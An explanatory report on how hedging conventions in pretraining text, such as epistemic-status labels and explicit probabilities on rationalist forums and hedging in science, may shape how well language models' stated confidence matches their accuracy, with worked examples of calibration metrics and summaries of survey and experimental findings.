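# How community hedging conventions in pretraining text shape the calibration of language models

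## Calibration, hedging and the training of language models

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Its output often signals how far a reader should rely on an answer. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, might output "Sydney", "I think it's Sydney" or "Sydney. I'm 90% sure." All three are equally wrong, but readers will treat them differently. The plain answer gives them no reason to check. "I think" gives them a weak reason, and they will disagree about how weak. Anyone can test the 90% claim, though only across many answers, by checking whether about nine in ten of those given with "90% sure" are right.

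Language models learn hedging phrases from text written by people, whose ways of expressing doubt vary by community. On rationalist forums, which are online communities devoted to careful reasoning, writers often open a post with an epistemic-status label (a note on how confident they are and why) and attach explicit probabilities to their claims. Scientists hedge by professional convention. Most people writing on the web do neither with much care. This report examines whether such conventions affect how a model expresses uncertainty, and whether that uncertainty matches how often the model is right. No published study isolates the effect of rationalist-forum text, so much of the evidence is indirect.

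### From predicting text to answering questions

Training starts with pretraining. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that did come next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce a penalty, the cross-entropy loss:

loss = average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens)

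Because the pretraining loss is logarithmic, it penalises overconfidence as well as ignorance. Suppose that, of a hundred documents containing the words "the capital of Australia is", 70 continue with "Canberra" and 30 with "Sydney". A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 and Sydney 0.1 has an average loss of 0.76. At 0.5 each, the loss is 0.69. At 0.7 and 0.3 it is 0.61, the lowest possible. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the general result that the expected loss is lowest only when the model reproduces the true distribution of outcomes.

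The pretraining loss rewards agreement with the text, whether or not the text is true. If 30 in 100 documents wrongly name Sydney as Australia's capital, then a probability of 0.3 for Sydney is a good prediction about the documents, even though the capital is Canberra. Hedges are also tokens, so the same loss that teaches a model which city tends to follow "is" also teaches it how often "I think" appears at that point in a quiz forum, a newspaper or a journal article.

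The product of pretraining is a base model, which continues a user's text and does not reliably answer it. Given the question about Australia, it may well produce four more quiz questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the process, divides it into three stages:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. As *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes in describing one such recipe, this stage keeps the next-token loss. The model still learns to reproduce text, but now it is text that developers picked as examples of how to answer.
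- **Preference tuning** starts from people's choices between pairs of outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict those choices, and the language model then "adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable", in the words of *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers. A cheaper method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves.
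- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** replaces human preference with a program that checks the result: whether the number matches, or whether the code passes its tests.

Reward-driven training no longer requires a model's probabilities to match a distribution of text. If the grader marks "Canberra" right and "Sydney" wrong, the best policy is to output "Canberra" every time, not seven times in ten. Whether a hedge raises or lowers the score depends on the grader. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) write in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that calibration is a natural consequence of the cross-entropy objective, but that a post-trained model may depart from it.

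### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. Kalai and colleagues borrow a 1982 example from the statistician A. P. Dawid, in which a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about a fraction *t* of the days when the forecast probability of rain is *t*. Guo and colleagues write the same condition for a model as P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

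No finite test can check every value of p. The usual substitute is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts *n* answers into *M* bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the answers:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of answers in bin *m*, acc is the fraction of them that are right, and conf is their mean confidence. If a model attaches "90%" to 100 answers and gets 70 right, and attaches "60%" to another 100 and gets 60 right, the gaps between accuracy and confidence are 0.20 and 0. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

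An ECE of 0.10 does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If the model had attached "70%" to the first hundred answers and got 90 of them right, the ECE would again be 0.10, this time from underconfidence. ECE also does not measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example got 130 of its 200 answers right. If it had attached "65%" to every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but nobody could have used that confidence to decide which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) both warn about this case.

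A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a model assigns more confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5, and the model with two confidence levels scores about 0.55. Yona and colleagues put most published methods between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In their simulation, a model that was wrong a quarter of the time, with near-perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.71, had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring its errors down to 5%.

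Poor calibration is often the easier fault to repair. In the worked example, a rule that replaced every "90%" with "70%" would bring the ECE to zero without changing the model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27 for four models' confidence ratings. These ratings were informative but on the wrong scale, and a remapping that kept them in order, fitted on a separate set of questions, cut the ECE to between 0.005 and 0.032.

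### Epistemic markers

Most people show how committed they are to a claim with words and phrases, called epistemic markers, rather than with percentages. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, drew on several decades of linguistics to sort these markers for tests on language models.

Weakeners, or hedges, lower a speaker's commitment to a claim, as in "I think it's Sydney" or "possibly Sydney". Strengtheners raise it. Some, such as "certainly" and "I'm sure", assert confidence outright. Others are factive verbs, such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose that a claim is true. "She realizes that Canberra is the capital" and its denial, "She doesn't realize that Canberra is the capital", both presuppose that Canberra is the capital. This is why "He realizes that Sydney is the capital" sounds odd as well as false. Evidentials name the source of a claim and can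 raise or lower commitment. "Wikipedia says" lends a claim support, whereas "I heard" distances the speaker from it.

None of these phrases has a fixed value. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked ten native English speakers for the lowest and highest confidence that various hedged answers conveyed. The average interval was 23 percentage points wide. Numbers are more precise but still approximate, since speakers round to fives and tens and "90%" commonly means "about 90%".

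People sometimes hedge for reasons other than doubt. Ulmer and colleagues point to research showing that people hedge more when addressing someone of higher status, and strengthen claims to persuade. A student who is certain of the answer may still write "I think" to a professor. So a model that copied human hedging perfectly would not necessarily hedge in proportion to its chance of being wrong.

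### Three properties that come apart

Researchers use the word "calibration" for at least three things, and a model can have any one of them without the others.

**Answer-distribution calibration** compares how consistently a model gives the same answer to a repeated question with how often that answer is right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample repeated answers, group them by meaning so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one, and treat the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If the most common answer makes up 70% of the samples on each of a set of questions, it should be right on 70% of those questions. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can read the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D directly. A model's answers can vary in this way even when no single answer expresses doubt. Kalai and colleagues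 asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

**Calibration of stated numbers** concerns the percentage a model writes when a prompt asks for one. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested both these percentages and answer frequency on the same short factual questions. The models, all from OpenAI and now old, consistently overstated their confidence in percentages. But when the researchers asked each question 100 times, the frequency of o1-preview's most common answer roughly equalled its accuracy.

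**Fitting use of verbal markers** is harder to score, because words have no agreed values. Ulmer and colleagues avoid the problem with Yule's Y, a statistic for two-by-two tables:

Y = (√(ad) − √(bc)) / (√(ad) + √(bc))

Let *a* be the number of right answers with a strengthener, *b* wrong answers with a strengthener, *c* right answers with a weakener and *d* wrong answers with a weakener. With counts of 40, 10, 10 and 40, Y is (40 − 10) / (40 + 10) = 0.6. A value of 1 means strengtheners appear only with right answers and weakeners only with wrong ones, and −1 means the reverse. Y ignores answers with neither marker, so a model can score well and still leave most of its errors unmarked.

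Yona and colleagues compare a model's wording with the distribution of its sampled answers rather than with the facts. They call a response faithful when its wording conveys to a reader about as much confidence as the model shows across repeated samples. On their summary score, 0.5 means that wording and confidence are unrelated, and they report that current models score between 0.5 and 0.7. A model that answers "certainly Sydney" every time it is asked for the capital of Australia is perfectly faithful but wrong.

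The table describes three imaginary models, each of which gets 70 of 100 questions right.

| | Share of samples that give the leading answer | Stated number | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% on every question | 95% | Always "The answer is X" |
| Model B | 100% on every question | 70% | Always "The answer is X" |
| Model C | 100% on every question | 95% | "Certainly" with the right answers, "I think" with the wrong ones |

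Model A is calibrated only in its answer distribution. Its stated numbers are 25 points too high, and its wording carries no information. Model B's stated numbers are calibrated, but its answers never vary. Model C has a Yule's Y of 1, although both its percentages and its answer frequencies are far too high. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, describes a case much like Model B's, in which fifty answers have a reported confidence of 70%, thirty-five are correct, and all fifty are worded as flat fact.

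Real models show the same separation, though less neatly. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by answer frequency over ten samples, then verbal hedges, and finally stated percentages. On questions with four options, some of the stated percentages fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing. Instruction tuning, the post-training that makes a model follow instructions, worsened the calibration of token probabilities and answer frequencies but improved that of hedges and stated percentages. When the researchers removed the answer options, hedges were better calibrated than token probabilities, with an ECE of 0.49 against 0.54, though both figures are poor. Because instruction tuning improved some kinds of calibration and worsened others,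 a finding that some kind of text or training "improves calibration" is hard to interpret unless it specifies which kind.

### Manner of speaking and belief

The main question is similarly ambiguous. Hedges in training text might change how a model phrases its answers, or they might change which answers it gives and how consistently it gives them when the same question is worded differently.

A language model's training text might name the capital of Australia only in sentences such as "I think the capital is Canberra, but I'm not sure." After training, the model might say "I think it's Canberra" in all of 100 samples, in which case the hedge has affected its wording but not the probability it assigns to Canberra. Or it might answer "Canberra" in 60 samples and "Sydney" in 40, without hedging either answer, in which case the hedge has lowered that probability but not affected the wording.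 Training could also produce both effects, or neither.

The training objective does not determine which will happen. Cross-entropy applies to the word "Canberra" in the same way whether "certainly" or "I doubt it's" comes before it. The model directly learns how probable "Canberra" is after those particular words. Experiments are needed to determine whether any of that carries over to a plain question without a hedge.

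There are three competing views of where a model's expressions of confidence come from. The copying view is that a model reproduces the way people hedge in similar passages. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the model has learned the wording of confidence without the track record behind it. The own-estimate view is that a model has an internal measure of how likely its answer is to be right, and that its stated confidence imperfectly reflects that measure. The later-training view is that post-training determines how often and how strongly a model hedges, regardless of what the model learned in pretraining.

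The views can each be partly true, but they give community conventions very different weight. If models copy the hedging in their pretraining text, a forum full of careful probabilities could matter a great deal, at least for prompts that resemble the forum. If models report their own estimates, the forum might supply the vocabulary but have little influence on the estimates. If later training determines how models hedge, a few thousand example answers that a developer selects could outweigh every epistemic-status label on the web.

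## How rationalist forums and scientists express uncertainty

Writers use both epistemic-status labels and explicit probabilities on LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning that opened in 2009, and on the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement. The two practices have separate histories, and a label need not contain a number. Scientists follow an older convention and express doubt within the sentence that makes the claim.

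### Epistemic-status labels

The labels began on personal websites. In *Epistemic State*, the blogger muflax (2011) explained why his pages carried tags such as "Epistemic state: believed", which appears on that page itself. He did not want to delete old essays whenever he changed his mind, but without a note readers might assume he still endorsed them, so the tag recorded his current attitude to the text.

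Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, adopted the idea and added a scale. *About This Website*, the site's guide to its conventions, lists eight confidence tags: certain, highly likely, likely, possible, unlikely, highly unlikely, remote and impossible. The words come, with one change, from the Kesselman list, a vocabulary for intelligence analysts in which "highly likely" means 86–99% and "remote" means 1–15%. A tag shows how well supported an essay is, or how likely its overall ideas are to be right. These can differ, since a writer may have little evidence for something that is probably true.

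The blogger Scott Alexander then began writing the tag as free text. According to quanticle, a LessWrong commenter who traced this history in 2018, Alexander used it mainly as a disclaimer on wildly speculative posts, and later writers treated it as a chance to be witty.

That comment was a reply to Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, a proposal to build the label into LessWrong. Authors would choose "Exploratory", "My Best Guess" or "Authoritative" from a menu, or leave it empty, and could add a remark in their own words. One commenter asked whether anyone had checked these options against existing posts, and nobody had.

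Most of the argument was about whether labels should be free text or chosen from a fixed list. The commenter quanticle wanted a fixed list so that readers could compare posts and software could filter them, and thought most existing labels added nothing. Vladimir Nesov objected that a fixed list would lose nuance, like a multiple-choice test on which every option is slightly wrong. Adam Zerner defended even a label as bare as "Casual", arguing that it suggests little research and middling confidence, since a surer or more sceptical author would probably have said so. Said Achmiz replied that reading between the lines takes shared cultural context, which Achmiz often lacked despite years of reading the site. Pattern listed what people were already putting in their labels, including belief in the idea, expertise in the subject, legal disclaimers and instructions for reading the post.

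Labels on the EA Forum were still free text in 2022, when *Epistemic status*, an explainer for newcomers, tried to describe good practice. It borrows a definition from Urban Dictionary, by which the label is a short disclaimer about how confident the author is, how much reputation the author would stake on the post and what tests the thesis has passed. The explainer then recommends five things to include where relevant:

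- biases, such as funding from an organisation that the post discusses
- the main reasons for the author's belief, which may not be the ones the post spends most time on
- qualifications
- the effort that went into the post
- who gave feedback, and broadly what they thought

Most of this is evidence that readers can use to form their own estimate. None of the thirteen labels the explainer quotes gives a probability that the post is right.

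Real labels vary in the information they give readers. One of the explainer's examples, "Pretty confident. But also, enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship", gives a level of confidence and a reason to discount it. Devon Zuegel's post *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing* (2018) has the label "High confidence about my own experience, mid-high confidence that it generalizes to others'". This rates two claims separately, so a reader can accept the first while doubting the second. Another label from the explainer, "I removed most weasel words for clarity, but that doesn't mean I'm very confident", shows that the author is less sure than the prose will sound.

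A label at the top of a post can replace hedges in the body. Zerner counted this as a benefit, since an author who has chosen "My Best Guess" can drop most of the qualifiers. Raemon had a similar case in mind, a post by Sarah Constantin that sounded much more confident than she was. Some readers complained, and she replied that she found it harder to think while adjusting her words to seem modest enough. Gwern now goes further, asking for declarative, unhedged prose on his site and reserving estimative words for probabilities. So a community that takes unusual care over uncertainty may hedge its sentences less than other writers do.

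The EA Forum explainer warns that readers often accept a post's conclusions even when a note calls them rough thoughts, and it advises authors who are very uncertain to repeat their doubts in the body of the post.

### Explicit probabilities

The usual argument for using numbers is that people can interpret the same words differently without noticing. In *Tristan Caplan's Tetlockian Glossary*, the economist Bryan Caplan retells a story about Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis. Kent asked colleagues what odds they had meant by a phrase they had all agreed to in a joint report on a possible invasion. One had meant about 80 to 20 in favour, another 20 to 80, and the rest were scattered in between. Caplan passes on his son's proposal that every serious book open with a glossary giving the probabilities its author means by words such as "likely".

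Numerical probabilities can also be scored against outcomes, whereas nobody can show that "this may well happen" was wrong. Raemon mentioned plans for a separate LessWrong feature in which posts would contain formal claims with probabilities and readers could add their own.

A stated probability can be scored only if it belongs to a definite claim. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the journalist Ezra Klein described a blogger who puts "60%" above "5,000 words of super aggressive argumentation". Such a post makes many claims, and it is unclear which of them has a 60% chance of being true, so the number can't be scored. Klein himself worried that readers may take the number as a sign of a careful, self-critical author and become less sceptical.

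Forecasting tournaments avoid the problem by asking questions that have an answer by a set date. A common way to mark the forecasts is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In December 2013, one forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before the new year. That forecast would score 0.0004 if the talks stayed suspended and 0.96 if they resumed.

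The Brier score rewards honesty. Suppose an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster states *q*. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. If *p* is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.25 for stating either 0.9 or 0.5. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Honest forecasts also score best on average under this rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The pretraining loss is the same quantity, applied to the next token rather than to an event.

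Calibration alone does not win tournaments, because the Brier score also rewards discrimination.

### How well calibrated the rationalist community is

The most detailed figures come from LessWrong's 2014 reader survey, which had 1,503 respondents according to *2022 Survey Results*. The survey asked ten trivia questions, such as the name of the densest planet, and had respondents estimate how likely each of their answers was to be right.

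At first, the results seemed to show that people were badly underconfident on easy questions and badly overconfident on hard ones. On the last question, about the best-selling video game, people who were 50% sure of their answer were right 13% of the time, and those who were 100% sure were right 44% of the time.

Another reader pointed out that sorting questions by difficulty can produce this pattern even when people are perfectly calibrated. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, the best policy is to guess heads with 80% confidence on every toss. Separating the tosses by result afterward makes the guesses look underconfident on the heads (80% sure, always right) and overconfident on the tails (80% sure, always wrong). A trick question is like a toss that lands tails, because nobody can know in advance that it is a trick. Calibration therefore has to be judged over all ten questions together,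 though this does not excuse the people who were 100% sure.

A reanalysis by one forum member did that for the 1,141 respondents whose answers were all usable. On average they expected to get 4.79 questions right and got 4.40, so they were overconfident by about 4 percentage points. Each additional 10 points of stated confidence went with 9.1 points of accuracy, where perfect calibration would give 10. The reanalysis accepted misspellings such as "femer" for femur. Under the original marking, the respondents were overconfident by 5.4 points.

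People with closer ties to the community did somewhat better. The 127 respondents with high scores from other users' votes were overconfident by 1.4 points, and the 91 who had attended a workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches calibration among other skills, were overconfident by 1.5 points. But the 260 respondents with the highest test scores were also overconfident by 1.5 points. The community may have taught its members calibration, or it may have attracted people who were already good at quizzes. With only ten questions, a single question can also change the result. Without the video game question, the 127 respondents with high vote scores show almost no overconfidence.

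These are respectable results for a group of volunteers, but they are old and concern trivia. Turnout has since varied widely, from a high of 3,083 in 2016 to a low of 61 in 2020. The survey also asked for a probability on every question, so it doesn't show whether the same people are calibrated in the posts that end up in a model's training data.

### What forecasters' explanations reveal

Research on forecasting tournaments comes closer to measuring text, because many forecasters explain their numbers in writing. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied explanations from the Good Judgment Project, the winning team in a geopolitical tournament that the US intelligence community's research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They dropped explanations of under ten words and kept only each forecaster's first one on each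 yes-or-no question, which left 55,463 forecasts with explanations, on 368 questions.

GPT-4o rated every explanation from 0 to 2 on sixty patterns of reasoning, and the researchers tested how well the ratings predicted accuracy. For a single forecast, they measured accuracy as the Brier score of the recent crowd's median forecast minus the forecaster's own score. A composite of the ratings had a weak correlation of 0.19 with this measure, but luck dominates any single forecast, since even events given a perfectly calibrated 10% chance happen one time in ten. The correlation rose to 0.51 for forecasters' average accuracy over a season. The composite was better at identifying poor forecasters than at separating good ones from the best.

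Several of the patterns concern expressions of confidence. In the statistical model for single forecasts, a negative weight means that forecasters did worse when they used a pattern. The largest negative weight went to "extreme confidence", which means writing that an event "will" or "will not" happen or is nearly certain. Speculative wording such as "could" and "might" had a smaller negative weight. The largest positive weight went to agreement between the explanation and the number, which requires the doubt in the words to match the size of the probability.

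The weights need careful reading because the patterns overlap, and each weight measures only what its pattern adds once the others are in the model. Karvetski and colleagues found a positive weight for calling an outcome inevitable or impossible, a separate pattern that sounds much like extreme confidence. Some events really are close to impossible, and forecasters who recognise them score well. The study is also correlational, so it does not show that forecasters would become more accurate by deleting every "might".

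The researchers also looked for explanations that give a level of confidence for each step of an argument, as the EA Forum explainer recommends for the different sections of a long post. Fewer than 1% of the explanations did this, even though the people writing them were competing on the accuracy of their probabilities, and the researchers dropped the pattern from the analysis.

Human readers were poor at identifying accurate forecasts. In the final season, other forecasters rated the usefulness of 5,190 of the explanations without seeing the probabilities. Their average ratings correlated with accuracy at only 0.07 and with the square root of the word count at 0.62, although longer explanations were no more accurate. The raters also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was the strongest predictor of inaccuracy in the accuracy model. In a later experiment with 42,809 explanations,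 readers' ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.19, compared with 0.16 for the composite, but length was again among the strongest correlates of their ratings.

The composite was a slightly better guide to single forecasts than the forecaster's track record, with average correlations of 0.16 and 0.13, but the track record was better for judging forecasters over a whole season. Accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 with accuracy in the next, compared with 0.55 for the composite. People on a forum can learn over the years whose "80%" to trust, but they can't tell from the number alone.

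### Hedging in science

A scientist who writes "these results suggest that the protein may regulate growth" has hedged twice, with "suggest" and "may". The linguist Ken Hyland, who studied hedging in research articles closely, gives three reasons why scientists hedge.

The first is accuracy. Some hedges limit what the sentence claims, as in "the protein generally regulates growth" or "by about 40%". Others, such as "may" and "probably", show how sure the writer is that the claim is true. The first kind doesn't express doubt, since a biologist can be certain that a protein generally regulates growth.

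Hedges also protect the writer. The phrase "the data indicate that" presents a claim as coming from the data rather than the writer, who then has less to take back if the claim turns out to be wrong. This gives writers some reason to hedge however likely a claim is to be true. Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, while trust in speakers who had hedged held up better.

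The third reason is deference to readers. Scientists who report a new finding are asking other specialists to change their minds, and some of those specialists will review the paper. Phrases like "we propose that" or "one possible explanation is" present the finding as an opinion that colleagues may weigh and reject. An author may be nearly certain and still write this way, because being blunter would seem like telling readers what to think.

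A single word can serve all three purposes at once. The "may" in the sentence about the protein might reflect weak evidence, caution about the authors' reputation or courtesy towards a rival laboratory, and readers can't tell which from the sentence alone. Hedging is also a convention of scientific writing. Specialists know how much to expect in a discussion section and notice when there is more than usual, but an outsider may mistake ordinary politeness for doubt.

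### Why a hedge is an imprecise signal

Even when a hedge expresses doubt, it does not specify how much. Ulmer and colleagues describe one linguistic theory that treats such words as thresholds, which would help explain the range of 17% to 89% for "possible" mentioned earlier. Under this theory, "possible" is true of any event whose probability exceeds some low value, including an event with an 89% chance, just as "some of the guests left" is true when most of them did. The listener has to infer how far above that value the probability is.

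Listeners use context to interpret probability phrases. According to experiments that Ulmer and colleagues review, people take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common. For example, a "good chance" of rain in a wet month suggests a higher probability than a "good chance" of snow in a dry one. Severity matters too. In one experiment, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. A plausible explanation is that doctors soften bad news, and patients who know this adjust the estimate upwards.

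Speakers also hedge more when the stakes are higher, for example when a poor financial decision could result. Because both rank and stakes affect hedging, the number of hedges in a piece of writing depends on the writer, the audience and the subject, as well as on how likely the claims are to be true.

Numbers avoid some of these problems. In the research that Ulmer and colleagues summarise, speakers tend to prefer words and listeners tend to prefer numbers, which makes sense if vagueness mostly protects the speaker. In medicine and intelligence analysis, where a misunderstanding can do serious harm, speakers also tend to prefer numbers. But rounding has its own conventions. People ordinarily round a 52% chance to "50%", but reporting a 50% chance as "52%" implies a calculation that nobody made. Unneeded precision can also seem pedantic.

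### What a text predictor could learn from each convention

A language model is pretrained on these texts without access to their authors or readers. What it could learn about confidence depends on where writers express doubt and on whether nearby text shows if the claim was true.

| Convention | Position | What it covers | Scale | Outcome in the same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text label | Head of the post | Usually the whole post | None | Rarely |
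| Fixed confidence tag | Page header | The whole essay | Eight words | Only if the author revises the page |
| Explicit probability | Beside the claim | One claim | Percentages, mostly round | In tournament records and graded predictions |
| Scientific hedge | Inside the sentence | One claim, or its scope | None | Almost never |

Labels come before the text they describe, so a model can use them to predict what follows. If essays tagged "unlikely" contain more claims that conflict with the rest of the training data than essays tagged "highly likely", a model could learn that connection without seeing whether the claims proved true, because the other documents would serve as a rough check. This is a possibility, not an observed result, and it is more plausible for a fixed scale, because free-text labels seldom repeat the same words and some are jokes, such as "Divine revelation", an example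 in the EA Forum explainer. If a post states its doubt only at the top and is too long for a model to process at once, the later parts appear without the label and sound more confident than the author was.

Scientific hedges are far more regular than those on rationalist forums. From enough articles, a model could learn that "suggest" and "may" cluster in discussion sections and are rare in methods sections. It could then write like a scientist without necessarily being able to tell a doubtful claim from one hedged out of politeness, since the articles use the same words for both. When a finding fails to replicate, the news usually appears years later in another paper, and the wording of the original doesn't change.

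Explicit probabilities come closest to teaching calibration, because each applies to a single claim and the outcome is sometimes known. The tournament data contain a question, a probability, an explanation and a result. Scott Alexander used to publish yearly lists of predictions with probabilities and later grade them, so readers could see what share of the "80%" claims had come true. In *About This Website*, Gwern describes an experiment in adding long-term predictions to the site's essays to test their ideas over time. However, most forum posts that mention a probability never report the outcome.

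Even with a complete record of outcomes, a language model that copied people's confidence could be miscalibrated, because their confidence depends on what they know. One question in the LessWrong survey asked for the name of a Norse god. Respondents gave their answers an average probability of 75% and were right 87% of the time. A model that always knows the answer is Odin but copies the 75% would be underconfident by 25 points. If the forum's members are experts on a subject and the model is not, copying their confidence would make the model overconfident, even if the members are well calibrated.

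## The view that models copy the way people hedge

Copying people's hedging made the model in the Norse god example underconfident, but overconfidence is probably more common. People tend to volunteer an answer when they think they know it, whereas a model answers whatever a user asks. A model that copies people's confidence will therefore often sound more confident than its knowledge justifies.

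The copying view rests on the fact that pretraining trains a model to predict hedges in the same way as any other words. From many sentences such as "I'm 90% sure it's Bergen", a model can learn after which questions, on which sites and in what company people write "90% sure", but not when it is itself right 90% of the time. To learn that, it would have to answer questions and find out whether it was right, which never happens during pretraining. On this view, a model's "90% sure" is a prediction of what an author would write, and readers who take it as a report about the model have misunderstood it.

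### How a calibrated forum could produce an overconfident model

In an invented example, members of a forum about Norwegian railways have posted 1,000 answers marked "90% sure", and 900 are right, so the members are perfectly calibrated. A model trained on the forum learns to write "90% sure" exactly where they would. But many of the facts appear only once or twice in its training text, and when it marks its answers to 1,000 new questions "90% sure", only 600 are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30.

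More pretraining on the same posts would not correct the phrase. A model that wrote "60% sure" would be calibrated, but this wording would raise its loss because nobody on the forum writes that.

Real people vary their confidence, so their hedges give a model more information to copy. Suppose the members write "90% sure" on 800 answers and "50% sure" on the other 200, and are calibrated at both levels. They have then written "90% sure" on 720 of their 820 right answers (88%) and 80 of their 180 wrong ones (44%). Now suppose the model chooses its answer first, then adds each confidence level as often as members do for right answers or for wrong ones. If it is again right 600 times in 1,000, the results are as follows.

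| Stated confidence | Members' answers | Members right | Model's answers | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 | 90% | 705 | 75% |
| 50% | 200 | 50% | 295 | 25% |

The model is overconfident at both levels. Yet its "90%" answers are right three times as often as its "50%" answers, and its AUROC is about 0.72, within the range that Yona and colleagues report for most published methods. So confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones is not by itself evidence against copying. The example assumes that the model makes the same sort of mistakes as the members do. If it invents a railway that no member would mention, it has no human doubt about that answer to copy.

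If models copy the way people hedge, they should pick up people's loose and non-literal uses of confident language along with the literal ones. Their hedging should also change with the subject, the listener and the language, even where their accuracy does not.

### What happens after a marker in the prompt

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues ran an early test on OpenAI models that are now long out of date. They placed one of fifty markers between a trivia question and its answer, so that GPT-3 had to complete "What is the capital of France? I think it's" or the same question followed by "We know it's". They used 200 questions from each of three collections, and 53 on capital cities.

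Averaged over the four question collections, GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after a weakener (a phrase expressing doubt) and 40% after a strengthener (a phrase expressing certainty). On TriviaQA, one of the four, accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Most of the loss came from factive verbs, such as "realize". On questions about capital cities, accuracy was 14% after "We realize it's" but 100% after many other markers. The gap on TriviaQA was smaller in GPT-4, which scored 82% with weakeners and 79% with strengtheners, than in GPT-3, which scored 47% and 39%.

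When GPT-3 answered correctly, it gave the right answer slightly less probability after a weakener on three of the four collections (53% against 55% on TriviaQA), and the remaining probability was spread more evenly among the other candidates. The effect of strengtheners was not simply due to unfamiliar phrasing, because a marker's predictability had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.03).

Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the Pile, a public corpus for training language models. In its section from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, markers of certainty, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error", appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. Markers of uncertainty, as in "I think this should work for you", appeared 222 times per million words in questions and 436 times in answers. A model that had learned this pattern might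 be less likely to produce the right answer after "I'm certain it's", because the phrase is more typical of people asking for help than of people giving it.

The detailed counts support only half of this explanation.

| Markers per million words | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| All certainty markers | 279.6 | 103.7 |
| "I know" | 245.2 | 69.0 |
| Other certainty markers | 34.4 | 34.7 |
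| All uncertainty markers | 222.3 | 436.2 |
| "I think" | 162.2 | 302.7 |
| Other uncertainty markers | 60.1 | 133.5 |

The difference in certainty between questions and answers comes entirely from "I know". Without it, the remaining strengtheners are equally common in both, and one of them, "it must be", is nearly twice as common in answers. "I know" is also a poor match for the markers in the experiment, since someone who writes "I know how to sort a list, but" is not introducing an answer. The difference in uncertainty is more robust, since the other weakeners are still more than twice as common in answers when "I think" is excluded.

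Percentages gave clearer signs of copying. Zhou and colleagues also tested seven phrasings that included a percentage, using 50 questions from each collection. After "I'm 90% sure it's", GPT-3 was right 57% of the time on TriviaQA. Performance usually peaked when the stated percentage was between 70% and 90%, and fell when it was 100%. In 21 of 28 combinations of phrasing and collection, GPT-3 assigned the right answer a lower probability after "100%" than after "90%".

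People seldom use "100%" literally. In a sample of 100 uses from Stack Exchange posts, 44 were negated, as in "not always 100% reliable". Half of those 44 expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Only three of the 100 claimed complete certainty. GPT-3 may have learned that "100%" tends to appear near expressions of doubt.

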